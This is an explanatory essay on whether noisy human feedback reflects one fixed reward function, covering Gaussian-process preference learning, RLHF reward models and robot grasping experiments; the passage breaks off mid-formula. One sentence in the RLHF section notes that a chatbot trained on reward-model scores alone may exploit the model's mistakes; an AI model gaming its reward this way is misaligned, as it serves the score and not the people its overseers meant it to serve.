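# Is There One Fixed Reward Behind Noisy Human Feedback?

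## The assumption, and why Gaussian-process methods make it

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods in which a machine learns what to do from people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches a robot arm try to lift a cup, or reads a chatbot's reply, and then rates the attempt or picks the better of two. A program uses these judgements to estimate a reward function, which gives each option or behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better ones. It then searches for behaviour with a high number. Engineers use these methods when an aim is easy to recognise but hard to write down. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give the example of a car's suspension, where ride comfort is hard to express as a formula but a passenger can easily tell which of two settings feels better.

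Most of these programs rest on the fixed-reward assumption: human answers are noisy readings of one reward function that does not change. Its simplest form is a model of ratings. Suppose someone scores a robot's attempts from 0 to 100. Write x for an attempt, described by the settings that produced it (grip force, say, and angle of approach), and y for the score. Then

y = f(x) + ε

Here f is the reward function and f(x) is the attempt's true value. The last term, ε, is an error drawn anew for each rating from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If f(x) is 70 and σ is 20, about two-thirds of ratings will fall between 50 and 90. The model is an approximation, because a Gaussian is unbounded and ratings must fall between 0 and 100. The errors are also independent, so an overly generous rating of one attempt doesn't help predict the error in the next.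 And f doesn't take the date of the rating or the identity of the rater as an input.

Many systems ask for a pairwise comparison instead, an answer that says which of two options the person prefers. People are poor at absolute judgements and tend to judge one thing against its neighbours, as Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, point out. The comparison model keeps f and adds a separate error to each of the two attempts, x and x′. The person picks whichever attempt has the larger sum of value and error. Since the difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ, it follows that

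P(x chosen over x′) = Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 σ) )

P stands for probability, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which gives the chance that a random draw from that curve falls below a given number. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. With σ at 20, an attempt worth 70 beats an attempt worth 60 in 64% of comparisons, and with a gap of 60 points the better attempt wins 98%. Under this model, reversals between close options are common, and every one is an error.

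Comparisons only partly determine f. Adding ten points to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling both σ and every value also leaves them unchanged, so *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fixes the scale of f by convention.

### From handwriting samples to chatbots

The comparison formula comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927 by the psychologist Thurstone. An observer who judges the same two weights or handwriting specimens on different occasions gives different answers. Thurstone concluded that the observer's inner response to a specimen fluctuates, and defined a scale on which the fluctuations form a bell curve. The distance between two specimens on that scale can then be calculated from how often the observer ranks one above the other. In the law's full form, each specimen can have its own spread, and the two fluctuations in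 a comparison can be correlated. Thurstone simplified the law in stages, and the last stage, Case V, makes all the spreads equal and the correlation zero. Case V is the √2 formula above, used in reverse to calculate distances from observed proportions. Thurstone recommended it for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be more useful.

A closely related model came from chess. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Each option has a positive strength, and the probability that one beats another is its share of their combined strength, so an option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. If each option's value is the logarithm of its strength, this probability again depends on the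 difference in values, but passed through the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of Φ. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two curves usually give very similar fits in practice.

Both models give each item its own number. That works for twenty handwriting specimens, but a robot's settings vary continuously, so nobody can judge them all. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) replaced the list of numbers with a function f that covers both tested and untested options. They started from an ideal chooser who always takes the option with the higher f, then added Gaussian noise to the values "to allow some tolerance", which gives the Φ formula. They note in a footnote that any other noise distribution would do in principle. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses the same hidden f, Gaussian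 noise and Φ.

Chatbot developers use the logistic version in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, then train it to imitate good replies written by people. Next, the model generates several replies to the same prompt, and annotators choose between them. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which estimates the reward function. It is often a second language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. Finally, they train the chatbot to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior, because a chatbot trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

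Liu and colleagues give an example in which an annotator compared two replies about the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred it. The reward model learns from this only that the second reply should score higher than the first. The probability of the choice is the logistic curve applied to the difference between the two scores. Cercola and colleagues present both this formula and Chu and Ghahramani's. The two approaches differ only in the shape of the curve and in how they estimate the scores. RLHF uses a neural network, while Chu and Ghahramani use a Gaussian process.

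### What a Gaussian process does with the answers

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before anyone has answered a question, it spreads its probability over a huge range of candidates for f. Each answer moves probability towards the candidates that fit it. The result is a predicted value and an uncertainty for every option, tested or not. For ratings with Gaussian errors, exact formulas give both.

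An answer about one option affects the model's estimate of another only through the kernel, the function that sets how strongly the values of two options are correlated. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) illustrates this with an invented subject, Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. Before any data arrive, the correlation is 0.80 for temperatures one degree apart, 0.41 for two degrees and less than 0.01 for five. After Alice's first 19 comparisons, none of which includes 18 degrees, the model cannot predict whether Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, it gives a probability close to 1 that Alice does, based on answers about neighbouring temperatures, although Alice has never compared 18 and 20 directly.

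Gaussian processes are attractive mainly because they reduce the number of questions people must answer. People tire and their time costs money, so *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) recommends Gaussian processes for experiments with a human in the loop. A trustworthy measure of uncertainty lets the experimenter skip questions whose answers are already predictable. This works only if there is one target, because Alice's answer about 19 degrees is evidence about 20 only if both values belong to the same f. The paper also pools different kinds of answer, such as choices between two robot gaits and ratings of how confident the person felt. To do so, it assumes that all the answers come from the same hidden function and are independent of one another given that function's values.

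A method that assumes a fixed reward can pool answers from different days. In *Personalized Optimization with User's Feedback*, Simonetto, Dall'Anese and colleagues (2019) tune systems such as the spacing of cars in a convoy while learning how comfortable the passenger finds it. They let engineering costs vary from minute to minute but assume that the passenger's satisfaction function stays fixed, so "it does not matter when the feedback is received". They add that the approach would still work if satisfaction changed slowly. That may be true if the changes are slow relative to the length of the experiment, but their update gives a rating from last month the same weight as one from today.

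The assumption of one target also matters when the program chooses what to ask. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option by using a model's predictions and uncertainty to decide what to test next. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analysed a rule in which the program adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted value and tests the option with the highest total. Suppose setting A has a predicted value of 70 and an uncertainty of 5, setting B has 60 and 15, and the multiple is 2. A totals 80 and B totals 90, so the person is given B to try. Other programs look for the question whose answer should reveal the most about f. Chu and Ghahramani suggested this for comparisons, and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) applied actively chosen comparisons to robots.

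In the rating model, with the kernel and σ held fixed, how much the uncertainty shrinks depends on which options the person has rated, not on the ratings they gave. Someone who gives an attempt 90 on Monday and 30 on Friday reduces the uncertainty exactly as much as someone who gives it 60 twice. If the program re-estimates σ as it goes, the conflicting ratings will raise σ, and the model will then treat the person's ratings as noisier measurements of the same f. Either way, the model doesn't account for the possibility that the person changed their mind.

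Proofs of convergence depend most on the assumption of a single f. They usually measure performance by regret, the gap between the value of the best option and the value of the option tested, summed over all rounds. Srinivas and colleagues proved that under their rule total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, for common kernels. For the smooth kernel in Alice's example, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Average regret therefore falls towards zero, and the value of the best option tested so far approaches the maximum of f. This result requires the maximum to be fixed. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, state that this kind of guarantee is generally impossible when the objective keeps changing. Bogunovic and colleagues (2016), in *Time-Varying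 Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, had already derived a lower bound on regret that applies to every algorithm in their drifting setting.

Gaussian processes can still handle a reward that changes over time if the kernel accounts for the change. In the model that Mandl and Kekkonen take from Bogunovic and colleagues, each round's f is mostly the previous round's f, mixed with a little of a new random function, and the kernel discounts older answers to match. At a drift rate of 0.01 per round, an option's current value has a correlation of 0.61 with its value 100 rounds ago and 0.08 with its value 500 rounds ago. Average regret then settles at a level that depends on the drift rate. By Mandl and Kekkonen's bound, drift has to be sixteen times slower to halve that level for the smooth kernel, again ignoring logarithmic factors. So the modeller, not the mathematics of Gaussian processes,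 imposes the fixed-reward assumption by writing a kernel that takes the option as input but omits the date and the person.

### Four parts that can fail separately

The assumption bundles together four claims, and a person can violate one while satisfying the rest.

Existence is the claim that one number per option can represent what the person wants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states it formally for chatbots as the assumption that there is a reward function such that, for every prompt and every pair of replies, the difference in reward determines the probability of choosing one over the other. Benavoli shows how this can fail with the thermostat. Alice wants one temperature for exercise and another for relaxing. If a question mentions neither activity, she may answer with either in mind, so her answers conflict, and in bad cases her choices even run in a circle. This is easy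 to fix when the cause is known, since one number for each combination of temperature and activity may be enough, but a program that has only the temperatures can't do this.

Stability is the claim that the reward for each option doesn't change, either during learning or afterwards. A man who gives up sugar finds black coffee unpleasant in the first week, but a month later he prefers it to sweetened coffee. Averaging all his ratings gives a middling score that matches neither his initial dislike nor his current preference. Ou and colleagues call this a practical weakness of preference-based optimisation, because users may change their objective midway while the method assumes a fixed underlying choice function. They complain that researchers commonly treat a reversed choice as noise "without a detailed inspection from the human perspective".

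Commonality is the claim that all raters share the same reward values. If one member of a household likes curry fiery and the other likes it mild, a cook who averages their scores may serve a medium curry that neither would have ordered. Thurstone thought pooling judges was safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way", but splits are ordinary among people rating chatbot replies. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and pooling their choices hides the disagreement. If 60 annotators in 100 firmly prefer reply A and 40 firmly prefer reply B, the reward model receives the same data as from a single annotator who wavers and picks A 60% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the resulting score depends on who took part and how the training weighs their answers, so it is not a neutral "human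 preference" and can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading some people's interests against others'.

Part of the assumption is that the remaining departures are noise, meaning independent random errors that average to zero. A teacher who marks a pile of essays in a good mood raises every mark in the pile, so the errors are not independent. Thurstone described the same thing in judges of handwriting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions annotators who reward a confident tone even when the reply is wrong. Such errors lean in one direction, so they never average out, however many replies an annotator sees.

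The noise claim matters more than it seems to, because how much averaging reduces error depends on how independent the ratings' errors are. Suppose ratings of the same attempt have errors with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 20 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, or 2 after 100 ratings. If any two errors instead have a modest correlation of 0.2, the standard error after 100 ratings is about 9.1. In general, for n ratings whose errors have standard deviation σ and pairwise correlation ρ, the standard error is σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

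| Number of ratings | Error of the average, independent errors | Error of the average, correlation 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 9.0 |

The right-hand column never falls below 8.9. With a correlation of 0.2, each error is the sum of a shared part, which has a standard deviation of 8.9 and is the same in every rating, and a private part, which has a standard deviation of 17.9. Averaging reduces only the private part. A hundred such ratings are therefore about as informative as five independent ones, and even a million are no more informative than five. A program that assumes independence will report an error of 2 after a hundred ratings, and may rank one attempt above another with high confidence when it is actually several points worse.

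Comparisons avoid some of this. A good mood that raises someone's opinion of both attempts by the same amount doesn't affect which one they choose, which is one practical argument for asking people to choose instead of rate. Comparisons don't remove a bias that favours one kind of attempt, such as the liking for a confident tone, because it raises only one of the two.

### What "true reward" could mean

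People who write down f mean different things by it. Some treat it as a psychological fact, meaning that the person has these values before anyone asks and reports them more or less accurately when answering. Similarly, Benavoli writes that if Alice's preferences are consistent, "we can assume that Alice has in mind a function" that assigns a number to each alternative.

The theorem behind that sentence supports a weaker claim. For a finite set of options, a function that reproduces someone's preferences exists exactly when those preferences meet two conditions. First, the person never prefers both x to y and y to x. Second, whenever the person prefers x to y, they also prefer x to z or z to y, for any third option z. Someone who meets both conditions behaves as if consulting a table of numbers, but the theorem leaves open whether such a table exists in their head. It also doesn't single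 out one table, because any transformation that keeps the order (squaring a set of positive values, for example) represents the preferences equally well.

That leaves f as a convenient summary of choices. Thurstone took this view, and called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the same view to chatbots. It says that using the Bradley–Terry model doesn't mean claiming that human values are literally a single number, and that one should treat the model as a local approximation to a complicated process. A summary of choices doesn't describe the person's inner life, so it can fail only by predicting badly, which one can check by testing it on choices that the program hasn't seen.

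Besides predicting choices, though, RLHF trains a machine to maximise the estimate, which makes sense only if a high estimate means the outcome is worth having. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as a partial view of a utility function "that characterizes desirable model behaviors". Here "true reward" means the standard that the machine ought to serve, and even a perfect prediction of people's choices may not match it. A function that predicts what a smoker buys will assign cigarettes a high value, even if the smoker wants to quit, and more purchase data will only make that estimate more precise.

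The case of the man who gave up sugar depends on how we interpret f. If f is a psychological fact, his taste has changed and the program should track it. If f is a summary, he needs two, one for before the change and one for after. If f is the standard that a coffee machine ought to serve, someone also has to decide whether the machine should have kept offering him sugar in the first week, when he disliked every cup without it. His ratings alone are not enough to decide this.

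## A robot hand that learned to grasp from one expert's ratings

The fixed-reward assumption has a good chance of holding for grasping. Anyone can see whether a robot hand has dropped a box, and a grasp that deserved a high score on Monday should deserve one on Friday. Still, the score is difficult to write as a formula. Engineers have devised many measures of grasp stability, but according to *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), robots that rely on them grasp less well than robots whose arms a person has guided through the motion. Daniel and colleagues therefore had a person watch the robot's attempts and score them. They wrote that the person can give only "noisy samples of his implicit reward function", and they described those samples with the rating model, y = f(x) + ε.

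They chose ratings even though they accepted that people are better at comparing than at scoring. A comparison carries at most one bit of information. In a review, the psychologist George Miller had put human capacity at 1.6 to 3.9 bits for stimuli that vary along one dimension, which is enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. Unlike a comparison, a rating also lets the expert show how much better one grasp is than another.

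### How the robot learns, and when it asks

The robot learns a policy and a reward model together. The policy is a probability distribution over control settings, and the robot samples settings from it for each attempt. For the hand, the settings are the positions of its 15 joints. The reward model is a Gaussian process that estimates the score the expert would give.

In each round, the robot tries a batch of settings drawn from the policy and reduces each attempt to a few features, which Daniel and colleagues call its outcome. In the grasping task, these features are the strengths of the forces at the fingertips, calculated from the torques in the joints. The robot has no camera and no information about the object. The reward model takes only the outcome as input, so it has to learn a function of a few numbers instead of the whole movement.

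Next, the program decides whether to consult the expert. It searches all the outcomes so far for the one most worth rating, which in the grasping trials meant the one most likely to beat the best outcome already rated. If the expert has already rated the outcome that comes top, the program asks nothing more in that round. If not, it checks whether

σ(o) / √β > λ

Here σ(o) is the model's uncertainty about the reward for outcome o, √β is the estimated standard deviation of the noise in the ratings, and λ is a threshold set by the engineer. If the ratio is above the threshold, the robot repeats the attempt in front of the expert, adds the new score to its data and searches again. If the ratio is below it, the robot stops asking for ratings in that round. This rule is meant to save the expert's time when a new outcome looks slightly better than the old ones only because of noise.

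Finally, the reward model predicts a score for every attempt in the batch, and the program uses these scores to update the policy. It gives exponentially more weight to attempts with higher scores, then fits a new distribution to the weighted attempts. A limit on how far the policy can move in one round keeps new attempts close to old ones. This also helps the reward model, because its predictions are reliable only near outcomes the expert has rated.

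Because of this design, the expert never rates the same outcome twice. This saves effort, but it leaves no data on test-retest consistency, the most direct check on whether the expert has a stable score to report.

### Programmed experts and human ones

Before using the real hand, Daniel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with five links that had to reach a target. They knew the true reward because they had defined it as 1,000 minus 100 for each unit of distance between the arm's tip and the target. They programmed an expert to return this reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to a fifth of a unit of distance. The policy had 100 parameters. To make the task harder, they gave the reward model the arm's joint angles instead of the position of its tip, so it had to learn the arm's geometry from the ratings.

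The researchers could run most settings ten times and vary the design because they used a programmed expert instead of a person, who would tire. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions and moderately reduced performance, while raising it about tenfold prevented the arm from learning the task. They also tried ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the 100 parameters, without a separate policy, but it had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

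These results show that the algorithm works when the fixed-reward assumption is true. They are not evidence that the assumption is true of people, because the expert was programmed to satisfy it. One could test how much the assumption matters by simulating an expert who violates it, for example by becoming 50 points stricter after every ten questions, but these experiments did not include such an expert.

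Daniel and colleagues compared the programmed expert with a human one, who gave scores by marking a vertical bar on a screen. The arm learned at a similar rate from both, which they took as justification for using the programmed expert elsewhere. This is the closest they came to testing the assumption, but the test is weak because it compares only how well the arm learned. An arm can learn well from ratings that drift or share a bias, provided these faults are small compared with the difference between good and bad attempts. The task also had an obvious right answer, since the person only needed to judge how far the tip was from the target. The human experts were the researchers themselves, according to the journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015).

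For the real task, a five-fingered hand had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The box weighed 350 grams, so a weak grip would not hold it. Each of the three trials had ten rounds of 15 grasps, and the expert could give any score from −1,000 to 1,000. There was no true reward to compare against, so the researchers graded the grasps separately afterwards: −1 if the hand failed to lift the box or let it slip when nudged, 0 if it held the box but turned it, and 1 if it held the box in its original orientation.

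The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials, requesting 6, 12 and 27 ratings respectively. In the third trial, the outermost joint of the thumb stopped working after about 80 attempts. The robot could no longer produce the grasps that had earned good scores, so its performance fell and it began to find another way of holding the box. The new grasps produced fingertip forces unlike any that the expert had rated, so the model's uncertainty was high and the program requested more ratings. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple reward by hand, based on the total force over all the fingers. With that reward, the robot learned to pick up the box but didn't keep it the right way round.

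They then started a new trial with a wooden pestle, which was similar in size to the box but different in shape. They gave the reward model the six ratings from the first box trial and allowed no new ones. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably.

This is good evidence for existence in this task, because one number for each pattern of fingertip forces was enough to capture what the expert wanted from a grasp. The pestle trial gives some support for stability, since old ratings still led to grasps that the researchers judged good. The trials didn't compare raters, so they didn't test commonality. We also can't tell from a handful of scores for different grasps whether the noise is independent or biased in one direction.

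When the thumb broke, the robot's body changed, but the expert's standard presumably stayed the same. Daniel and colleagues describe the method as robust to sudden changes in the environment, but this example doesn't show that it can handle a change in what the expert wants. If the expert had begun to care more about a gentle grip, the robot would have kept producing the same forces. Its uncertainty about those forces would have stayed low, so under its rule it would not have asked for new ratings, and the expert would have had no chance to report the change.

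### Why a contradiction makes the model surer

The formulas for the Gaussian process show why the model's uncertainty would have stayed low. Let R be the list of ratings so far, and let o₊ be a new outcome. The predicted reward and its variance (the square of the uncertainty) are

μ(o₊) = kᵀ K⁻¹ R

σ²(o₊) = k(o₊, o₊) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

In these formulas, k(o₊, o₊) is the variance before any ratings, and the vector k holds the kernel's values between the new outcome and each rated one. The matrix K holds the kernel's values between the rated outcomes, with the noise variance β added to its diagonal. The formulas assume a prior mean of zero. With any other prior mean, one subtracts it from the ratings and adds it back to the prediction.

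R appears only in the first of the two formulas, so the scores do not affect the uncertainty as long as the kernel and β are fixed.

Suppose that before any ratings the model predicts a value of 50 for a grasp, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the noise in the expert's ratings has a standard deviation of 10. The expert rates the grasp 80. The prior variance is 400 and the rating's variance is 100, so the predicted value moves 400/500 of the way from 50 to 80, to 74. The new variance is 1/(1/400 + 1/100) = 80, a standard deviation of 8.9. The expert then sees the same grasp again and rates it 40. The predicted value falls to 58.9, and the variance falls to 1/(1/400 + 2/100) = 44.4, a standard deviation of 6.7. The model's uncertainty about the grasp's value has fallen again, even though the two ratings differ by 40 points.

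A score of 40 was also very unlikely under the model. After the first rating, the model predicted that the next would be around 74, with a standard deviation of 13.4 including noise, so a score at least as far from the prediction as 40 had a probability of about 1%. An engineer could use this probability to raise an alarm, but the variance formula doesn't include it.

Daniel and colleagues avoid the worst of this by estimating the noise from the ratings instead of fixing it. Their program repeatedly re-estimates β and the kernel's settings by choosing the values that make the ratings so far most probable. In the example, re-estimating β alone raises the standard deviation of the noise from 10 to 24.2.

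| Ratings so far | Noise | Predicted value | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 (fixed) | 50 | 20 |
| 80 | 10 (fixed) | 74 | 8.9 |
| 80, 40 | 10 (fixed) | 58.9 | 6.7 |
| 80, 40 | 24.2 (re-estimated) | 55.8 | 13.0 |

The contradiction now makes the model less sure, as it should, but the model applies the new noise level to every grasp. If the expert had scored an unrelated grasp once, with no conflict, the model's uncertainty about that grasp would also rise, from 8.9 to 15.4.

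The larger noise estimate also makes the program request fewer ratings. Suppose λ is 1.5 and an unrated grasp has an uncertainty of 20. Before the re-estimation, the ratio is 20/10 = 2, so the robot requests a rating. Afterwards, the ratio is 20/24.2 = 0.83, so it doesn't. (The journal version includes the noise in σ, which changes the ratios to 2.2 and 1.3 but not the decisions.) If the expert contradicted the earlier score because of a change of mind, the program now requests fewer of the ratings that might have revealed it.

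More ratings don't help the model detect that the expert has changed their mind. Suppose the expert gives the grasp fifty ratings of 80 and then fifty of 40. The noise estimate settles at about 20, and the predicted value settles at about 60, a score the expert never gave, with an uncertainty of only about 2. The result would be the same if the expert had alternated between 80 and 40, because the formulas don't depend on the order of the ratings.

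In practice the two scores would belong to slightly different grasps, so the program can re-estimate the kernel instead of raising the noise estimate. If the new kernel lets values change quickly from one grasp to the next, a tiny difference in finger force can account for the 40 points.

With comparisons, the uncertainty does depend on the answers, and surprisingly, it can fall further when they conflict. In one example, a person compares the same two grasps twice, and the model uses the same prior and noise as before and treats the two values as unrelated. The uncertainty about the gap between the values starts at 28. By a standard approximation that fits a bell curve to the peak of the posterior, it falls to about 16 if the person picks the same grasp both times, but to about 11 if they switch. This makes sense if the reward is fixed, because two wins for the same grasp leave open whether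 it is somewhat better or vastly better, while a split suggests that the two are nearly level. If the person switched because their taste changed, the model is wrong, and its uncertainty is again at its lowest.

### Better noise around the same reward

Several recent methods keep a single fixed f and model the errors around it better. They can tell careful answers from unreliable ones, but they don't allow for a standard that changes over time, which needs something like a kernel that discounts old answers. They also don't correct systematic errors, such as chatbot raters' preference for a confident tone.

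Some options are harder to judge than others. A chemist may compare familiar small molecules with confidence but hesitate over an unfamiliar family. Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, ask the user to name a few examples, called anchors, that they expect to judge reliably. The noise variance at option x is then

σ²(x) = a · exp(−q(x))

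where a sets the overall level of noise and q(x) measures how densely the anchors cluster around x. Say that a is 400. Far from any anchor, σ is 20, and an option worth 10 points more than its rival wins 64% of comparisons. Where q is 2 for both options, σ falls to 7.4, and the same gap wins 83%.

Comparisons can't separate noise from value very well, because doubling both leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Sinaga and colleagues therefore estimate the noise from the anchors instead, and use it to steer the search away from options that are hard to judge.

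They tested three such search rules on mathematical functions and on existing data about people's preferences for 100 kinds of sushi and 85 kinds of candy. Their main measure was the value of the option found minus ten times its noise, and on this measure the new rules generally beat ordinary ones. That gain is partly built in, because the new rules penalise noise with the same weight and the ordinary rules don't penalise it. Judged only by the value of the option found, the new rules were merely competitive on the sushi data and on functions with three or four inputs. Two of the three beat their ordinary counterparts on the candy data, but only one stayed competitive on a function with six inputs. The search was faster when the anchors were close to the best option, so the method helps most when users already know roughly where the good options are.

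Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025), users pick an option and then choose one of four labels, from "very confident" to "very uncertain". Each label has its own noise level u, and the probability of choosing x over x′ is Φ((f(x) − f(x′)) / u). People use these labels differently, so the researchers first calibrate them for each user by showing a known reward function for room temperature and recording how large a gap in value the user associates with each label. The method also shrinks the model's uncertainty around options that users have compared, and shrinks it further when they said they were confident, regardless of whether their answers agree with one another.

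In simulations, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned reward function and the true one. They compared their method with three earlier ones based on Gaussian processes, including Chu and Ghahramani's.

| Simulated task | Comparisons | With stated uncertainty | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room temperature | 50 | 0.995 | 0.909 |
| Carrying coffee over a cluttered table | 50 | 0.965 | 0.800 |
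| Responding to a car that changes lanes | 100 | 0.876 | 0.725 |

These are large gains, but the simulated user gave ideal feedback. The program calculated each confidence label from the true gap between the two values, so every answer showed which option was better and roughly by how much. The earlier methods received only the choice.

Peng and colleagues also ran studies with eight people. In the first, participants answered as though a function the researchers supplied were their own, and then rated what the program had learned. The average rating was 7.2 with calibrated confidence labels, 5.5 with no labels and 5.0 with uncalibrated ones. In this study, asking about confidence improved the ratings only when the program had learned what each person meant by the labels. In a more realistic task, a robot fetched an apple past a row of plants and a rack, and people compared its routes. The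 averages were 7.5 with calibrated labels, 6.5 with uncalibrated ones and 5.3 with none. With calibration, the average rose to 8.6 when the program could ask extra questions while its uncertainty stayed high.

Peng and colleagues list users who revise their opinions within a trial as one case where their method fails. A label of "very confident" describes how sure the person is at that moment. The man who gave up sugar could be very confident in the first week that he disliked black coffee, and just as confident a month later that he preferred it. The method would treat these as two precise measurements of one value, which are harder to reconcile than if he had been less confident.

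Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, applied the same idea to the vibrations of a game controller. They rejected the kind of rating that Daniel and colleagues used, arguing that scores drift. Someone may rate a vibration 5 early in a session and 3 later, after feeling a wider range. Their 13 participants instead made 40 comparisons each and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The model's noise level ranged from 9.0 for the least confident answers to 0.01 for the most confident, so it treated a "very sure" answer as almost free of error.

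The learned models then predicted 92.3% of new choices correctly. Each participant made only four of these choices. One was between the model's best and worst vibrations, and another repeated an earlier pair with the positions swapped. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without confidence ratings on the same people, so the study shows that the whole system works but not how much the confidence ratings add. Participants also tuned a favourite vibration by hand. On average, the model ranked this favourite above 81.2% of the possible settings, so it placed almost a fifth of them higher.

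Zhang and colleagues are unusually explicit about assuming stable preferences. They treat the person's preference function as "approximately stationary throughout a short session", and list fatigue, habituation and changes between sessions among the things their model leaves out. The 40 comparisons took just under 13 minutes on average, so this assumption may well be reasonable for vibrations. They also checked their algorithm on a simulated user with a fixed reward function.

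People also often can't tell two options apart, and a forced choice then adds a coin toss to the data. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* allows the answer "no difference", using the psychological concept of a just-noticeable difference, the smallest gap that a person can detect. The values and errors are as in the usual comparison model, but the person states a preference only when the perceived gap exceeds a threshold γ. For an option that is better by d, the probabilities are

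P(better one chosen) = Φ( (d − γ) / (√2 σ) )

P(worse one chosen) = Φ( (−d − γ) / (√2 σ) )

and the rest of the probability goes to "no difference". With d at 10, σ at 20 and γ at 15, the better option wins 43% of the time and the worse one 19%, and the person reports no difference in the remaining 38%.

The threshold lets a fixed reward explain answers that would otherwise look incoherent. Suppose three soups are worth 50, 60 and 70 to a diner, the threshold is 15 and there is no noise. The diner reports no difference between the first and second or between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. If "no difference" had to mean equal value, no set of numbers could fit those answers. Benavoli also aims to account for limits on what people can tell apart, as part of a general framework for learning preferences with Gaussian processes.

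The method is designed for cases where producing each new option takes substantial resources and the person can compare it only with the previous one. In tests on seven standard mathematical functions, 10% to 34% of comparisons between random pairs would have ended in "no difference". After 30 rounds, the method had the lowest average regret on all seven. On the Branin function, for example, its final recommendation fell 0.020 short of the best possible value, compared with 0.031 with γ set to zero. It also ordered 90% of random pairs correctly, compared with 82%. When the model still accepted ties but the program chose its next option by a standard rule that ignored the threshold, regret on Branin was about twice as high.

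Like the programmed expert in the reaching task, the simulated user here followed the model that the method assumes. An existing method, EUBO, had lower regret than the new method when the user could always tell the options apart, but higher regret once about one comparison in ten was a tie.

In the real trial, three operators ran a machine that turns plant-based ingredients into a meat substitute. Each changed the temperature, water feed and screw speed as the program suggested, and judged the product while it was still warm. In about 30 comparisons, each operator reported no difference two to four times, which is close to the rate at which the threshold began to help in the simulations. All three were satisfied with the final settings. They then made one to four attempts of their own to improve on them, and none preferred the result. The trial had no other method for comparison and no known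 best setting, so it mainly shows that operators can use the method in a working day. The model also has no term for carry-over from one sample to the next, although operators always compared a fresh sample with the one before it.

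## Pairwise choices that no single ranking can fit

Methods that allow for ties or unsure answers keep one reward function and change only the errors around it. But some patterns of choice don't fit any reward function, however well one models the errors. Suppose a person tastes three soups, A, B and C, two at a time, ten times for each pair. A beats B in 8 of the 10 trials, B beats C in 8, and C beats A in 8. These choices break transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so no ranking from best to worst can account for them.

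The standard model fits these choices badly. Each soup wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same value and predicts 50% for every pair. The log-likelihood measures the fit. It is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the person's answers, and values nearer zero are better. For the standard model it is 30 ln 0.5 = −20.8. A model that permits cycles can predict 80% for each winner, which gives 3 × (8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2) = −15.0. This model makes the answers about 320 times more probable with only one extra number (three instead of two). Luck is also unlikely to explain the pattern. If every choice were a coin toss, 24 or more of the 30 would go the same way round the circle in only about one experiment in 700.

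This person has a clear favourite in every pair of soups, but a program that assumes a fixed reward would model the soups as about equally good and the person as hardly able to tell them apart.

### A model that permits cycles

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, challenged the existence part of the assumption by changing one line of Chu and Ghahramani's model. Write g(x, x′) for the strength of the preference for x over x′, so that the probability of choosing x is the logistic curve applied to g. The standard model sets

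g(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′)

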